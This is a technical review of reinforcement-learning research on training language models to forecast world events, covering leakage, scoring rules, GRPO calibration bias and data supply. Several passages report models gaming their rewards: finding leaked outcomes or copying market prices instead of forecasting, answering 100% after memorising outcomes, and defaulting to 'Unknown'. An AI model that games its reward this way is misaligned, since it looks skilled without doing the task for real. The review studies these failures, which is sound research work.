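Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) measure the accuracy of automatic resolution more completely in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*. Their system wrote 1,499 questions in the autumn of 2025 and resolved them the following January. Three copies of an agent running Google's Gemini 3 Pro searched the web for each outcome, and a fourth agent, running Anthropic's Opus 4.5, decided the 131 questions on which they disagreed. An expert forecaster then resolved 100 of the questions by hand and found four errors: two questions had been resolved the wrong way,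 and two should have been annulled. From this small sample, the researchers estimate an error rate of 4.9%, with a plausible range of 1.6% to 9.8%.

Annulment was the system's weak point. Three of the 100 questions had no valid outcome, one because a US government shutdown had stopped the collection of the data it relied on, and the system caught only one of the three. The Gemini agents alone would not have annulled any of the 1,499 questions. They tended to rely on search-result snippets without checking whether the criteria allowed the source. Even so, Bosse and colleagues estimate that about 4% of their questions needed annulment, compared with a historical rate of about 8% on Metaculus. At the expert's average of 13 minutes a question, checking the full set by hand would have taken about 325 hours.

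### How later information gets in

A model that searches the web during a backtest should find only pages from before the forecast date. The usual safeguard, a search engine's date filter, works badly. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) shows a page with a stated date of January 2024 that mentions the Nobel Peace Prize awarded that October. Goel also worked on OpenForesight, which helps explain why its pipeline uses stored news snapshots instead of a live search engine.

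El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, measured how often date-filtered searches return later information, using 393 resolved Metaculus questions. They used Google's date filter to search for pages from before each question opened, collected about 100 pages per question, and had a language model rate how much later information each page contained. For 71% of the questions, at least one page gave a strong clue to the outcome, and for 41%, at least one page revealed it outright. With DuckDuckGo, the figures were 81% and 55%. These percentages are estimates, since the rating model agreed exactly with human raters on about three-quarters of a sample of pages.

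The leaks came about in four ways:

- A website updates an old page. A missile-tracking page from 2017 listed launches up to 2023.
- Old articles acquire new surroundings. Beside an article from 2016, a list of related stories mentioned a North Korean missile launch in December 2023.
- The page carries the wrong date. One that was supposedly last updated in 2020 mentioned Finland joining NATO in 2023.
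- Something is missing. A timeline of conflict between the US and Iran up to 2025 contained no war, which answers a question about whether there would be one by 2024.

El Lahib and colleagues then asked a model to forecast 93 questions for which Google had returned a page revealing the answer. Its average Brier score was 0.242 with only clean pages, almost the same as with no pages, and 0.108 with only the pages that contained strong clues or the answer. Leaks would improve scores less in an ordinary backtest, which would include questions without leaks and mix the revealing pages with many others. Still, a model in training could earn much larger rewards by learning to find revealing pages than by learning to forecast from clean ones.

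A search engine's ranking can reflect later events even when every later page is removed. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with a filter for pages from before December 2018, and the results gave prominence to the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous only after the pandemic began. Snapshots keep the text of the pages from changing but do not fully solve this problem. OpenForesight picks its passages with a recent language model, which may also have learned what later became important.

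Leakage may also come from what the forecasting model learned in its earlier training. Its knowledge cutoff is supposed to prevent this, but developers publish cutoffs as a guide for users and do not guarantee them. Qwen3 has no official cutoff. When prompted for one, it usually outputs October 2023 or June 2024, but its developers released the finished weights in April 2025. OpenForesight's training questions run from January 2024 to April 2025, so the model's earlier training data may already have covered some of the events. Chandak and colleagues accept this risk in training and use only later events for their tests.

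Finally, the question can reveal information without stating the answer. Someone reading the news in mid-June 2025 would learn from the Ukrainian question that parliament was about to vote on a new prime minister. Paleka and colleagues cite a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A forecaster who knows in 2025 that the question has already resolved can infer that the answer is No, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026.

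Questions written from news articles have a related bias, since newspapers mostly report things that happened. One yes-or-no question in an earlier dataset asked whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit. Nobody would ask this unless it had happened. Paleka and colleagues trained a small language model from 2021 on four-option questions from that dataset, without giving it any news. It answered up to 80% of later questions correctly, compared with 25% for guessing. When they generated new questions with a better model and better instructions, its accuracy fell to 55%. Much of a model's apparent skill at forecasting can therefore come from patterns in how another model wrote the questions.

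### What a wrong label does to the score

Even a careful pipeline will record the wrong outcome for some questions. Polymarket has settled some markets incorrectly, and Paleka and colleagues cite error rates of 1% to 5% for an automatic resolver. Wrong labels do particular damage under the logarithmic score, even when there are only a few among thousands.

Turtel and colleagues used this score as the reward in *Future-as-Label*. If the event happens, the reward is the natural logarithm of the stated probability *p*; otherwise, it is the logarithm of 1 − *p*. A forecast of 0.9 earns −0.11 when the event happens and −2.30 when it does not. Unlike the Brier score, which cannot exceed 1, the logarithmic penalty grows without limit as a wrong forecast approaches certainty. *Future-as-Label* kept probabilities between 0.001 and 0.999, which caps the penalty at 6.9.

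Paleka and colleagues work through an example in which the label is wrong for a fraction η of questions, whatever their subject. An event with true probability *p* then has a recorded outcome of Yes with probability

η + (1 − 2η)*p*.

Suppose η is 5% and an event is 99.9% likely. It will be recorded as Yes only 94.9% of the time. A forecaster who gives the true probability of 99.9% receives almost no penalty when the record is Yes and a penalty of 6.9 when it is No, for an average of about 0.35. A less accurate forecast of 90.9% lowers the average penalty to about 0.21.

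The same thing happens across a whole set of questions. Let the true probabilities be spread evenly between 0 and 1, and compare two forecasters who know all of them. One reports them honestly and has an average penalty of ½ + η. The other also reports them honestly, but never goes below some limit *t* or above 1 − *t*. The average penalty for this cautious forecaster is

½ + η − *t*(1 + 2η) − ln(1 − *t*).

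Setting the derivative with respect to *t* to zero gives the best limit:

*t*\* = 2η / (1 + 2η).

If every label is correct, the best limit is zero, and the forecaster does best by reporting its actual estimate. If 5% of labels are wrong, the best limit is 9.1%, so the forecaster does better by keeping its forecasts between 9.1% and 90.9%. Bosse and colleagues found that 2% of the outcomes in the sample they checked were reversed. At that error rate, the best limit is 3.8%.

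At an error rate of 5%, this caution lowers the average penalty only slightly, from 0.550 to 0.545. The effect is concentrated in forecasts close to certainty, where a wrong label adds the most to the penalty. Under the Brier score, too, the best forecast for the 99.9% event becomes 94.9%, but still forecasting 99.9% raises the average penalty by only 0.0025, compared with 0.15 under the logarithmic score. Both scores train the model to predict the recorded outcome instead of the actual one. Real errors are unlikely to be spread as evenly as in this example, since they are more common on ambiguous questions, so the formula is not a practical guide to setting the limit.

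### Using a market's price as the label

A trainer can grade forecasts against a prediction market's price instead of the recorded outcome. Levy explains why with a die. The probability of rolling a six is 1/6, but the outcome is always 1 or 0, so a correct forecast of 1/6 never gets the maximum reward, and after a six, a forecast of 100% gets more. If the label were 1/6, the correct forecast would earn the maximum reward every time. Nobody knows the true probability of an election result, but the price in a busy market is an estimate of it. Levy relies on the efficient-market hypothesis, the theory that prices already reflect the available information.

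Using market prices as labels removes the luck of individual outcomes and the wait for them, but any error in the price becomes an error in the grade. Suppose a market puts an event at 30% when its true probability is 50%. If outcomes are the labels, a forecast of 50% has an average Brier score of 0.25 and a forecast of 30% has 0.29, so training favours the true probability. If the price is the label and the penalty is the squared distance from it, 30% scores a perfect zero and 50% scores 0.04. Training then penalises the more accurate forecast, and the outcome is never used to correct the error.

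*Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* (2019) discusses proxy scoring rules, which score human forecasters against an estimate built from the group's own forecasts when the outcome is unavailable. These rules measure accuracy only if the estimate is unbiased. Market prices, which could also serve as the estimate, can be biased by thin trading, herding and traders' mistakes, according to the survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026).

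*Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that training a model only on market prices makes it hard to surpass the market, and recommends combining prices with outcomes. In one such scheme, if the market probability was 60% and the event happened, any forecast from 60% to 75% counts as correct. Trainers can also give less weight to markets with few participants.

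Training on market prices creates another form of leakage, because a model can look up the crowd's forecast instead of making its own. In October 2026, Levy added a note to the thesis reporting that 8 of the 1,024 news summaries used in the experiments contained the market's price or a figure close to it. That is too few to explain the thesis's main result, but Levy has since switched to real outcomes. *Reinforcement Learning on Forecasting Will Give Us a Superhuman Forecaster*, which Levy wrote under the name ivy0, reports that training on prices from busy markets carried over poorly to other questions. Levy suspects that the model had learned to find good forecasts online.

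### Which kinds of cheating remain

Grading against a past outcome rules out several tricks that work on other graders. The vote in Kyiv was over before the model made its forecast, so the model's answer could not affect who won. A wrong name is marked wrong however persuasive the reasoning, whereas a model marking an essay might be swayed by it. There is also no short list of test cases to satisfy, unlike with the leap-year function.

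The model can still get the right answer without forecasting. It may find the outcome in the question or a retrieved page, remember it from its training text, or guess it from the way a question-writing model writes about the news. A more accurate grader would not help here, because the grade is already correct. The trainer has to keep the information away from the model.

The surest way to keep the outcome from the model is to ask about events that have not happened yet. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) describes training questions that a model wrote from current web pages, with resolution dates three to seven days after the forecast. Neither the question nor the live web can reveal an outcome that does not exist yet, although a model with web access can still copy other people's forecasts. The drawback is having to wait for the answers, which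 backtesting was meant to avoid. Keeping the wait to a week also limits training to events that resolve within that time.

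## How does an outcome change the model?

The Brier score gives the best forecast the highest reward on average, but standard GRPO can turn those rewards into an update that favours a worse forecast.

### Why honest forecasts earn the most

Let *q* be the true probability of an event, meaning the probability that the available evidence supports, and let *p* be the probability the model reports. The reward is −(1 − *p*)² if the event happens and −*p*² if it does not. The expected reward is therefore

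−*q*(1 − *p*)² − (1 − *q*)*p*².

Multiplying out the brackets gives −*p*² + 2*pq* − *q*, which is the same as

−(*p* − *q*)² − *q*(1 − *q*).

Only −(*p* − *q*)² depends on the forecast. It is zero when *p* = *q* and negative otherwise, so the average reward is highest when the model forecasts the true probability. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule. The other term, −*q*(1 − *q*), comes from the randomness of the event. For an event with a true probability of 0.7, this term is −0.21. The average reward is then −0.21 for a forecast of 0.7, −0.22 for 0.6 and −0.25 for 0.9.

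The penalty has to square the distance between the forecast and the outcome. If it used the distance itself, then for an event with a 70% chance of happening, a forecast of 0.7 would receive an average penalty of 0.42, and a forecast of 1 would receive only 0.30. A model trained on that penalty would learn to answer 100% whenever an event was more likely than not.

A model can also earn more reward by finding better evidence. Suppose a closer reading of the news would divide a set of 70% events into equal numbers of 90% events and 50% events. The average penalty for honest forecasts would then fall from 0.21 to 0.17. In *ALPHABET*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model that searches a news archive before it forecasts, and they divide its shortfall in expected reward into two parts. The information gap comes from evidence the model failed to find, and the reporting gap comes from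 stating a probability that its evidence does not support.

### How GRPO can favour the wrong forecast

When the task is a forecast, each attempt that GRPO compares ends in a probability. Subtracting the group's average reward takes the same amount from every attempt, so it does no harm. Ye and colleagues prove that it only shortens the average update slightly, by a sixteenth in a group of 16, without changing its direction. Adding a constant to every reward makes no difference. Thinking Machines' *Forecasting with RL*, a recipe for users of the company's training service, adds 1 to the negative Brier score, so a forecaster who always answers 50% gets 0.75 instead of −0.25. In its example run, 128 training steps raised the average reward from 0.80 to 0.83. The relative sizes of the differences in reward matter because training depends on differences as small as these.

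Standard GRPO divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) describes this number as a measure of how much the attempts' rewards differ. With right-or-wrong marks, it is largest when the attempts split evenly and zero when they all get the same mark. If one attempt in 32 succeeds, the standard deviation is about 0.17, and dividing by it raises the successful attempt's advantage from 0.97 to about 5.6. If half succeed, each successful attempt's advantage rises from 0.5 to 1.

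*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) objected that dividing by the group's standard deviation weights questions unevenly according to their difficulty. In mathematics, though, the division cannot give a wrong answer a higher score than a right one. The answer to the baker's problem is always 177, so a correct attempt scores above the group's average if any attempt fails.

A forecasting question has no such fixed answer when the model makes its forecast. Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.7, and the model forecasts 0.6 in half of its attempts and 0.9 in the other half. The 0.6 forecast is better because it is closer to 0.7.

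| | Event happens (70%) | Event does not happen (30%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for 0.6 | −0.16 | −0.36 | −0.22 |
| Reward for 0.9 | −0.01 | −0.81 | −0.25 |
| Advantage of 0.9, mean subtracted | +0.075 | −0.225 | −0.015 |
| Advantage of 0.9, also divided by standard deviation | +1 | −1 | +0.4 |

With only the mean subtracted, 0.9 has a negative average advantage, so training correctly favours 0.6. The event happens more often than not, but the penalty for 0.9 when it doesn't happen is three times the gain when it does. The standard deviation is also three times as large when the event doesn't happen (0.225 compared with 0.075), so dividing by it makes the gain and the penalty equal. Because the gain is more frequent, 0.9 now has a positive average advantage, and training favours it.

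Each real question has only one outcome, so the averages describe what happens over many questions with similar evidence. Without the division, a forecast of 0.9 on 100 such questions gains 5.25 from the 70 events that happen and loses 6.75 on the 30 that do not. With the division, it gains 70 and loses 30.

Without the division, training favours 0.9 over 0.6 only if the event is more than 75% likely, the midpoint of the two reports. With the division, training favours 0.9 whenever the event is more than 50% likely. The 50% threshold would also apply to a group split evenly between 0.9 and 0.99, so the model could keep moving towards certainty. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes that in groups of two, the division leaves only the sign of the difference between the rewards, so the update depends on which forecast did better, not on how much better it did.

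### The shifted target

Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, worked out this bias for events with two possible outcomes. Ye and colleagues extended the analysis to questions with more outcomes. Their Proposition 2 shows that, in large groups, dividing by the standard deviation has the same effect on the direction of the average update as replacing the true probability with a different target. For a yes-or-no question, the new target is

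(*q* / σ₁) / (*q* / σ₁ + (1 − *q*) / σ₀),

where σ₁ is the standard deviation of the rewards if the event happens and σ₀ is the standard deviation if it does not. (The full formula adds a tiny constant to each, to avoid dividing by zero.) In the example, 0.7/0.075 is 9.33 and 0.3/0.225 is 1.33, so the target is 9.33/10.67, or 0.875. The model learns as if a 70% event were 87.5% likely.

The target depends on the model's current forecasts, so it moves during training. If the attempts shift to an even split between forecasts of 0.8 and 0.95, the target rises to about 0.94. Bereket and Leskovec describe this as a feedback loop, because more confident forecasts make the next update favour even more confidence.

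The same formula can also set the target too low. If the attempts are split between 0.2 and 0.4, the target for the 70% event is 0.50. If they are split between 0.4 and 0.6, the two standard deviations are equal and the target is correctly 0.70. Ye and colleagues therefore claim only that the division distorts the target, not that it always causes overconfidence. Their proof also assumes that every attempt at a question has the same evidence, but the attempts in their own training searched the archive separately and could find different articles.

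### What happened in training

Bereket and Leskovec first tested GRPO on artificial data, where they knew the true probabilities. They created 10,000 yes-or-no questions in 20 categories, gave each category its own chance of a Yes, and trained a very simple model to pick a forecast between 1% and 99% for each question. With standard GRPO, the model settled on 1% for categories below 50% and 99% for categories above it. Its expected calibration error was 0.239, compared with 0.002 when they removed the division. Accuracy, which counts only whether a forecast falls on the right side of 50%, was 75% either way.

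They then trained Qwen3-4B to predict the results of real laboratory experiments. Each question asked whether turning down one gene would strongly affect a particular pattern of activity in a cell's other genes. The calibration error was 0.292 when training divided by the standard deviation and 0.036 when it did not, while accuracy was 67% and 68% respectively. Two other reinforcement learning methods that do not divide by the standard deviation also produced well-calibrated models, which is further evidence that the division caused the poor calibration.

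The gap in the laboratory result would have been smaller if the researchers had tested the standard GRPO model at its best point. Its score on validation questions began to fall early in training, but they tested it at the same late stage as the other models to see where it would end up. Both experiments used a logarithmic reward. For the Brier score, Bereket and Leskovec only simulated the advantages, and they found the same bias.

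The pattern was similar for questions about world events. In their 2025 Polymarket experiments, Turtel and colleagues found that 39.3% of the forecasts from a model trained with standard GRPO were below 10% or above 90%. The figure was 7.9% for a model trained without the division. Extreme forecasts are appropriate for some questions, so these shares do not measure error directly, but individual answers were clearly overconfident. One question asked whether President Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times during an appearance with President Macron. The model's reasoning described this as extremely unlikely, and its forecast was exactly zero.

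Ye and colleagues ran the most direct test on world events. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, with a Brier reward and with a logarithmic reward, each with and without the division. They compared 3,188 forecasts from each version on events from March to May 2026. Most questions had more than two possible outcomes, so the Brier score here sums the squared errors across all outcomes and ranges from 0 to 2.

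| Reward used in training | Brier score with division | Brier score without division |
|---|---|---|
| Brier | 0.763 | 0.673 |
| Logarithmic | 0.779 | 0.687 |

The division made the probabilities worse under both rewards. In the main results, the untrained model scored 0.731, so training with the division appears to have made the probabilities worse than no training at all. But the outcome the model rated most likely was right about as often with the division as without it, and the small differences were not statistically significant. Accuracy doesn't reflect the problem, because moving a forecast from 70% to 99% doesn't change which outcome is rated most likely.

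About half of the gap under the Brier reward comes from failures to give a usable forecast. The model trained with the division failed 121 times, compared with 3 times for the model trained without it, and each failure received the worst possible score of 2. Excluding these failures reduces the gap from 0.09 to roughly 0.04. Failures were rare in both models trained with the logarithmic reward (10 and 13), so almost all of that gap comes from the probabilities. The researchers' significance tests account for the choice of test questions but not for variation between training runs.

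Removing the division has become common in forecasting work, including the training on OpenForesight. But Turtel and colleagues warn that it makes updates more sensitive to unusually large errors, and some of their model's answers switched between English and Chinese or broke down into gibberish. They added penalties for such text and for leaving out an explanation. In a larger run with these safeguards, 13.1% of forecasts fell in the extreme ranges and gibberish was less common.

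### Brier or logarithmic rewards

Like the Brier score, the logarithmic score is proper, so in theory both favour the same forecasts. But the forecasting company Mantic found that training was more stable with the Brier score when it trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b on around 10,000 questions (*Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, a guest post for Thinking Machines, March 2026). Mantic suggests this may be because the Brier score lies between 0 and 1, which makes the updates less variable.

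The limit could matter when an unlikely event happens. Suppose two attempts give an event probabilities of 2% and 10%, and it happens. Their Brier rewards differ by 0.15 and their logarithmic rewards by 1.61. If the attempts had instead given it 60% and 70%, the differences would be 0.07 and 0.15. The difference is therefore about twice as large for the unlikely event under the Brier score, but about ten times as large under the logarithmic score. Without the division to even out these differences, a few unlikely events could dominate an update.

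Mantic gives no figures for its comparison, and a later experiment found little difference in overall accuracy. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained the same model on 7,076 questions with five different proper scores. They dropped the division and the usual penalty for drifting from the original model, so that only the score would shape the forecasts. On 965 test questions, the model's Brier score was 0.1861 before training, 0.1648 after training with the Brier score, and 0.1653 after training with the log score. The log-trained model was the best calibrated, with a calibration error of 0.043, compared with 0.057 for the Brier-trained model.

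These researchers kept probabilities between 0.001 and 0.999, as *Future-as-Label* did. This limit may have prevented the instability that Mantic saw. Ye and colleagues, who used a similar limit, note that it makes the logarithmic score slightly improper. If an event has a probability of 0.05%, a model that reports zero scores higher on average than one that reports the true probability.

The choice of score mattered more for one other proper score, which concentrates its penalties around 50%. It produced the weakest of the five trained models, with a Brier score of 0.1731 and a calibration error of 0.095. Only 27% of the training questions resolved Yes, so many good forecasts were probably well below 50%, where this score differs little from one forecast to another. Properness determines which forecast gets the highest reward, but GRPO trains the model using differences in reward between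 attempts. Most of the scores were tested with only one training run. When the researchers repeated the Brier and logarithmic runs with three random seeds, the small differences in overall performance varied with the seed, so the results give no strong reason to prefer either.

### Rewards for open-ended answers

An open-ended question requires a reward for both the answer and the stated confidence. Let *a* be the chance that the model's answer is right and *c* the confidence it reports. The table compares four possible rewards. The last two columns give the highest average reward the model can earn by choosing *c*, first for any *a* and then for *a* = 5%.

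| Reward | If right | If wrong | Best average | Best average at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy alone | 1 | 0 | *a* | 0.05 |
| Ordinary Brier | −(1 − *c*)² | −*c*² | −*a*(1 − *a*) | −0.0475 |
| Adapted Brier | 2*c* − *c*² | −*c*² | *a*² | 0.0025 |
| Accuracy plus adapted Brier | 1 + 2*c* − *c*² | −*c*² | *a* + *a*² | 0.0525 |

Rewarding accuracy alone doesn't train a model to report its confidence honestly, since a right answer earns 1 whether the model reports 5% or 99%. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 factual questions, some of which lacked the paragraphs needed to answer them. The model's calibration error on these questions was 0.53 before training, 0.37 after training on accuracy alone, and 0.03 after training with a reward that also scored its confidence. Accuracy was almost the same with both rewards (63.0% and 62.1%,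 respectively). But on six other sets of questions, training on accuracy alone raised the average calibration error from 0.40 to 0.46.

The ordinary Brier score has the opposite fault, because the model can get the maximum of zero by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and reporting zero confidence in it. Damani and colleagues fix this by adding 1 for a right answer, which gives the adapted Brier score in the table. Its average is *a*² − (*c* − *a*)², so the model scores highest on average when it chooses the answer most likely to be right and reports that answer's true chance of being right.

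The same fix fails with the logarithmic score because its penalties have no limit. If the model gives an answer with a 50% chance of being right and reports 50% confidence, it earns 0.5 on average for accuracy and loses 0.69 on the logarithmic score, for a total of −0.19. It would get a higher total, 0, by giving a deliberately wrong answer and reporting zero confidence.

*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* tested three of the rewards in the table, but not the ordinary Brier score, on questions about world events. The paper's "Brier score" is the adapted version. Rewarding accuracy alone made the model so poorly calibrated that its average adapted Brier score was negative, which is worse than reporting zero confidence every time. Rewarding the adapted Brier score improved both accuracy and calibration, but the model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence in about 40%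 of its attempts.

This happened even though a real guess gets a higher reward than "Unknown" in theory. Suppose one attempt names a candidate with 5% confidence and the others answer "Unknown" with 0% confidence. The guess gets a reward of −0.0025 if it is wrong and 0.0975 if it is right, so a rare success only slightly reinforces guessing. Adding an accuracy term raises the reward for a correct guess to 1.0975 and leaves the penalty for a wrong one unchanged.

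With the combined reward, "Unknown" fell to about 4% of attempts. Accuracy was higher than with the adapted Brier score alone, and the adapted Brier score was about the same on the validation questions. The validation set is small, so minor differences in accuracy would be uncertain, but the fall in "Unknown" answers is too large for the choice of questions to explain.

Some other proper rewards would probably make the problem worse. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) analyses a hybrid of the Brier and logarithmic scores that gives honest low-confidence answers only about half the reward they get from the adapted Brier score. It penalises mistakes made near certainty almost as heavily as the logarithmic score does. Adding a mark for accuracy increases the reward for a correct low-confidence answer, but the model still does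 best to report 5% when its guess has a 5% chance of being right.

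## How much reward can world events supply?

The supply of reward depends on how many resolved questions researchers can make and how much a model learns from each one. Questions are now cheap to make and fairly plentiful, but a model learns little from each one because a single outcome is partly luck.

### Counting the questions

*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* describes in detail how to make training questions in bulk. The pipeline generated three candidate questions for each of 248,321 news articles, or 744,963 in total. A validity check left 295,274. Keeping only the best question from each article left 157,260, and dealing with those that gave away their answers left 150,500. Removing questions with numerical answers cut the number to 62,279. The final dataset, OpenForesight, contains the 52,183 questions that resolved after 1 January 2024.

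About one article in five therefore supplied a training question. Roughly 88,000 other questions passed the quality checks but were dropped because their answers were numerical. A team that could score numerical forecasts could have kept many of them.

The training set cost about $2,200 to make, or roughly four cents a question. The 302 test questions cost about $800, or $2.65 each, because Chandak and colleagues made them more carefully, using stronger models and web searches. That figure excludes the time they spent on manual review. The final training run took about 1,000 chip-hours on H100s, processors commonly used for AI training. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, the run would have cost about $2,000, close to the cost of the training set.

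Other groups have trained on anything from a few hundred questions to more than 100,000.

| Training set | Size | Source of the questions |
|---|---|---|
| Levy, market-price experiment | 512 | Polymarket |
| Ye and colleagues | 1,028 events | Polymarket |
| Afifi and colleagues | about 2,100 | Polymarket |
| Turtel and colleagues, first experiments | 10,000 | Polymarket |
| Mantic | about 10,000 | Written by a language model |
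| OpenForesight | 52,183 | Written by a language model from news |
| Turtel and colleagues, larger experiments | 110,000 | 10,000 from Polymarket, the rest written by a language model |

Mantic's questions are all about whether an event will happen before a certain date, and they cover August 2024 to December 2025, according to the company's guest post for Thinking Machines. These datasets are a respectable size for reasoning research. OpenForesight is slightly larger than the 48,000-problem mathematics dataset that Cheng and colleagues used to test how far the effects of mathematics training spread.

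*Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* identifies public databases of economic, health and weather statistics as a further source of questions, because their data is already in a form that a program can convert. It estimates that the economic databases alone could supply hundreds of thousands of questions, even from a limited period.

### What more questions have achieved

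Chandak and colleagues measured the effect of dataset size by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, on different-sized subsets of OpenForesight. For each subset, they trained the model for a long time, picked the version that did best on the validation questions, and tested it on the 302 test questions. Accuracy and the adapted Brier score both kept improving as the training set grew. Training on OpenForesight raised the model's accuracy by 25 percentage points, above that of Qwen3-235B-A22B, a model about 30 times its size.

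The curve was still rising at the largest size, so more questions would probably have helped. But Llama had more room to improve than most current models. The researchers chose it because it had not been through any reinforcement learning, and it started from a poor score. Some of its improvement may have come simply from learning to reason before answering. Qwen3-8B, which already had reasoning training, improved from 19.3% to 22.4% on the validation questions after training on 20,000 questions of the same kind.

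Adding more training questions brought diminishing returns in Turtel and colleagues' experiments. Their untrained model had a Brier score of 0.215 on the Polymarket test questions. Training on 10,000 questions lowered it to 0.199, and training on 110,000 lowered it to 0.190. The 0.190 score also reflects combining seven forecasts for each question, which usually improves accuracy by itself. Using eleven times as many questions therefore improved the score by at most a further 0.009, and the 95% confidence intervals of the two trained models overlap.

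At the other extreme, Afifi and colleagues trained a small open model with only one pass through about 2,100 questions, and it outperformed all the leading models they tested. This was probably enough because such a model already has most of the skills it needs. A few thousand outcomes can correct a general habit such as overconfidence or wasteful searching, because every question gives evidence about the same habit. Learning how coalition talks tend to end, or how often regulators miss their deadlines, would take many questions on each topic.

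Questions with obvious answers make the training set larger, but models learn little from them. Afifi and colleagues note that when the outcome is clear from the news, all competent forecasters find it and make similar forecasts. GRPO then has almost no differences between forecasts to compare. As models improve, more questions become obvious to them. Mantic's model stopped improving before its training run ended, so Thinking Machines lists harder questions among the next steps.

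Mathematics problems also provide more training because a model can practise on each one repeatedly. Turtel and colleagues showed their model each forecasting question only once, in the order the events happened, because a second pass led to severe overfitting. Once the model had learned that an event happened, it could earn a high reward by answering 100% without weighing the evidence. But Chandak and colleagues made five passes through OpenForesight, so repetition does not always ruin training.

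### A narrow selection of events

OpenForesight covers a narrower range of outcomes than its size suggests. About 45% of its answers are people's names and another 20% are places. The rest include countries, job titles, sports teams, colours and currencies. (These percentages seem to describe a larger, earlier version of the dataset, since the ten most common categories alone contain 57,516 questions, more than the final total.) A model trained on it gets a lot of practice at predicting who will be appointed or where something will be held, but very little at predicting how much something will cost or why a policy will fail.

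The choice of newspapers narrows the selection further. *Forbes* supplied 44% of the source articles and the *Hindustan Times* 32%. Reuters and the Associated Press, two of the largest news agencies, do not allow Common Crawl to collect their pages.

Prediction markets are also biased towards certain topics. According to Chandak and colleagues, who draw on earlier work by Paleka's group, all of the main ones have too many questions about American politics. Polymarket also leans towards cryptocurrency prices, Metaculus towards technology and Kalshi towards sport. Manifold, where people trade with play money, has many questions about its users' private lives.

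Similar questions also tend to have related outcomes. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* gives the example of economic indicators, many of which rise and fall together with the world economy. The loss can be large. If *n* outcomes have the same chance of a Yes and each pair has a correlation of *r*, they tell a forecaster as much about that chance as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

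independent outcomes would. With 50 questions and a modest correlation of 0.1, the result is about 8.5. A database that generates 50 questions about this month's economy may therefore be worth fewer than ten unrelated ones.

### Questions that expire

A mathematics problem from 1990 is still useful for training, but a forecasting question loses its value once a model's training text covers the outcome, because the model can then recall the answer. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* points out that such a model can answer without searching for evidence or reasoning about it, so training on the question develops neither skill. Anyone who trains a model on text up to the end of 2025 has to replace every question in OpenForesight.

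Researchers can run the pipeline again on newer articles. OpenForesight averages about 3,300 questions per month of news, so six months from the same five outlets would yield around 20,000. The newest models always have the fewest usable questions, and their developers can get more only by waiting for events to happen. They could train an older model on more questions, but they would give up the newer model's abilities. A model trained on a short period can also learn habits that suit only that period. For example, one trained on economic questions from a boom might do badly in a recession.

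Some older events may remain usable because models remember them poorly. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* describes an experiment in which Wen and colleagues asked models which of two published research ideas had done better on a benchmark. Models not trained for the task did no better than chance, even when they knew about the individual papers. A model that Wen's group trained on 7,000 such pairs picked the better idea in 77% of 1,500 pairs from after its knowledge cutoff. If such comparisons worked for companies, products or films, decades of past events would become usable. Nobody has yet established whether training on them improves forecasting in general.

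### What one outcome can teach

Information theory sets a limit on how much a yes-or-no outcome can convey. The unit is the bit, which is the information gained by learning the result of a fair coin toss. If an event has probability *q*, its outcome carries on average

−*q* log₂ *q* − (1 − *q*) log₂(1 − *q*)

bits. This is 1 bit when *q* is 0.5, about 0.47 bits when *q* is 0.9, and only 0.08 bits when *q* is 0.99. An event that was almost certain to happen conveys very little by happening. The outcomes of all 110,000 questions in Turtel and colleagues' larger training set would fit in a file of 14 kilobytes.

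Even this figure overestimates what a model can learn, because much of the information may be random. The result of a fair coin toss provides one bit of information, but training on it doesn't make a model better at forecasting coin tosses.

The effect of luck is easier to see with two forecasters. Suppose that a large number of events each have a true probability of 0.7. One forecaster says 0.7 every time and the other says 0.6. When an event happens, their Brier scores are 0.09 and 0.16, so the better forecaster wins by 0.07. When it doesn't happen, the scores are 0.49 and 0.36, and the better forecaster loses by 0.13. The average advantage of the better forecaster is

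0.7 × 0.07 − 0.3 × 0.13 = 0.01.

This small advantage has to show through large swings from one question to the next. The two possible results, +0.07 and −0.13, are 0.20 apart, so the standard deviation of the difference is

0.20 × √(0.7 × 0.3) ≈ 0.0917.

Over *n* independent questions, the standard error of the average is 0.0917/√*n*. Researchers often want a difference of at least two standard errors before they treat it as real. The expected advantage reaches that size when

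0.01 = 2 × 0.0917/√*n*,

which gives *n* ≈ 336. It takes about 340 questions to distinguish a perfect forecaster from one who is consistently ten percentage points off. Even then, the worse forecaster would have the better average about 2% of the time.

For a true probability *q* and a consistent error of *d*, the same calculation gives

*n* = 16*q*(1 − *q*)/*d*².

Halving the size of an error quadruples the number of questions needed to detect it. Detecting a 20-point error takes about 84 questions, and a 5-point error takes about 1,340. Correcting the large errors of an untrained model therefore takes far fewer questions than gaining the last few points of accuracy.

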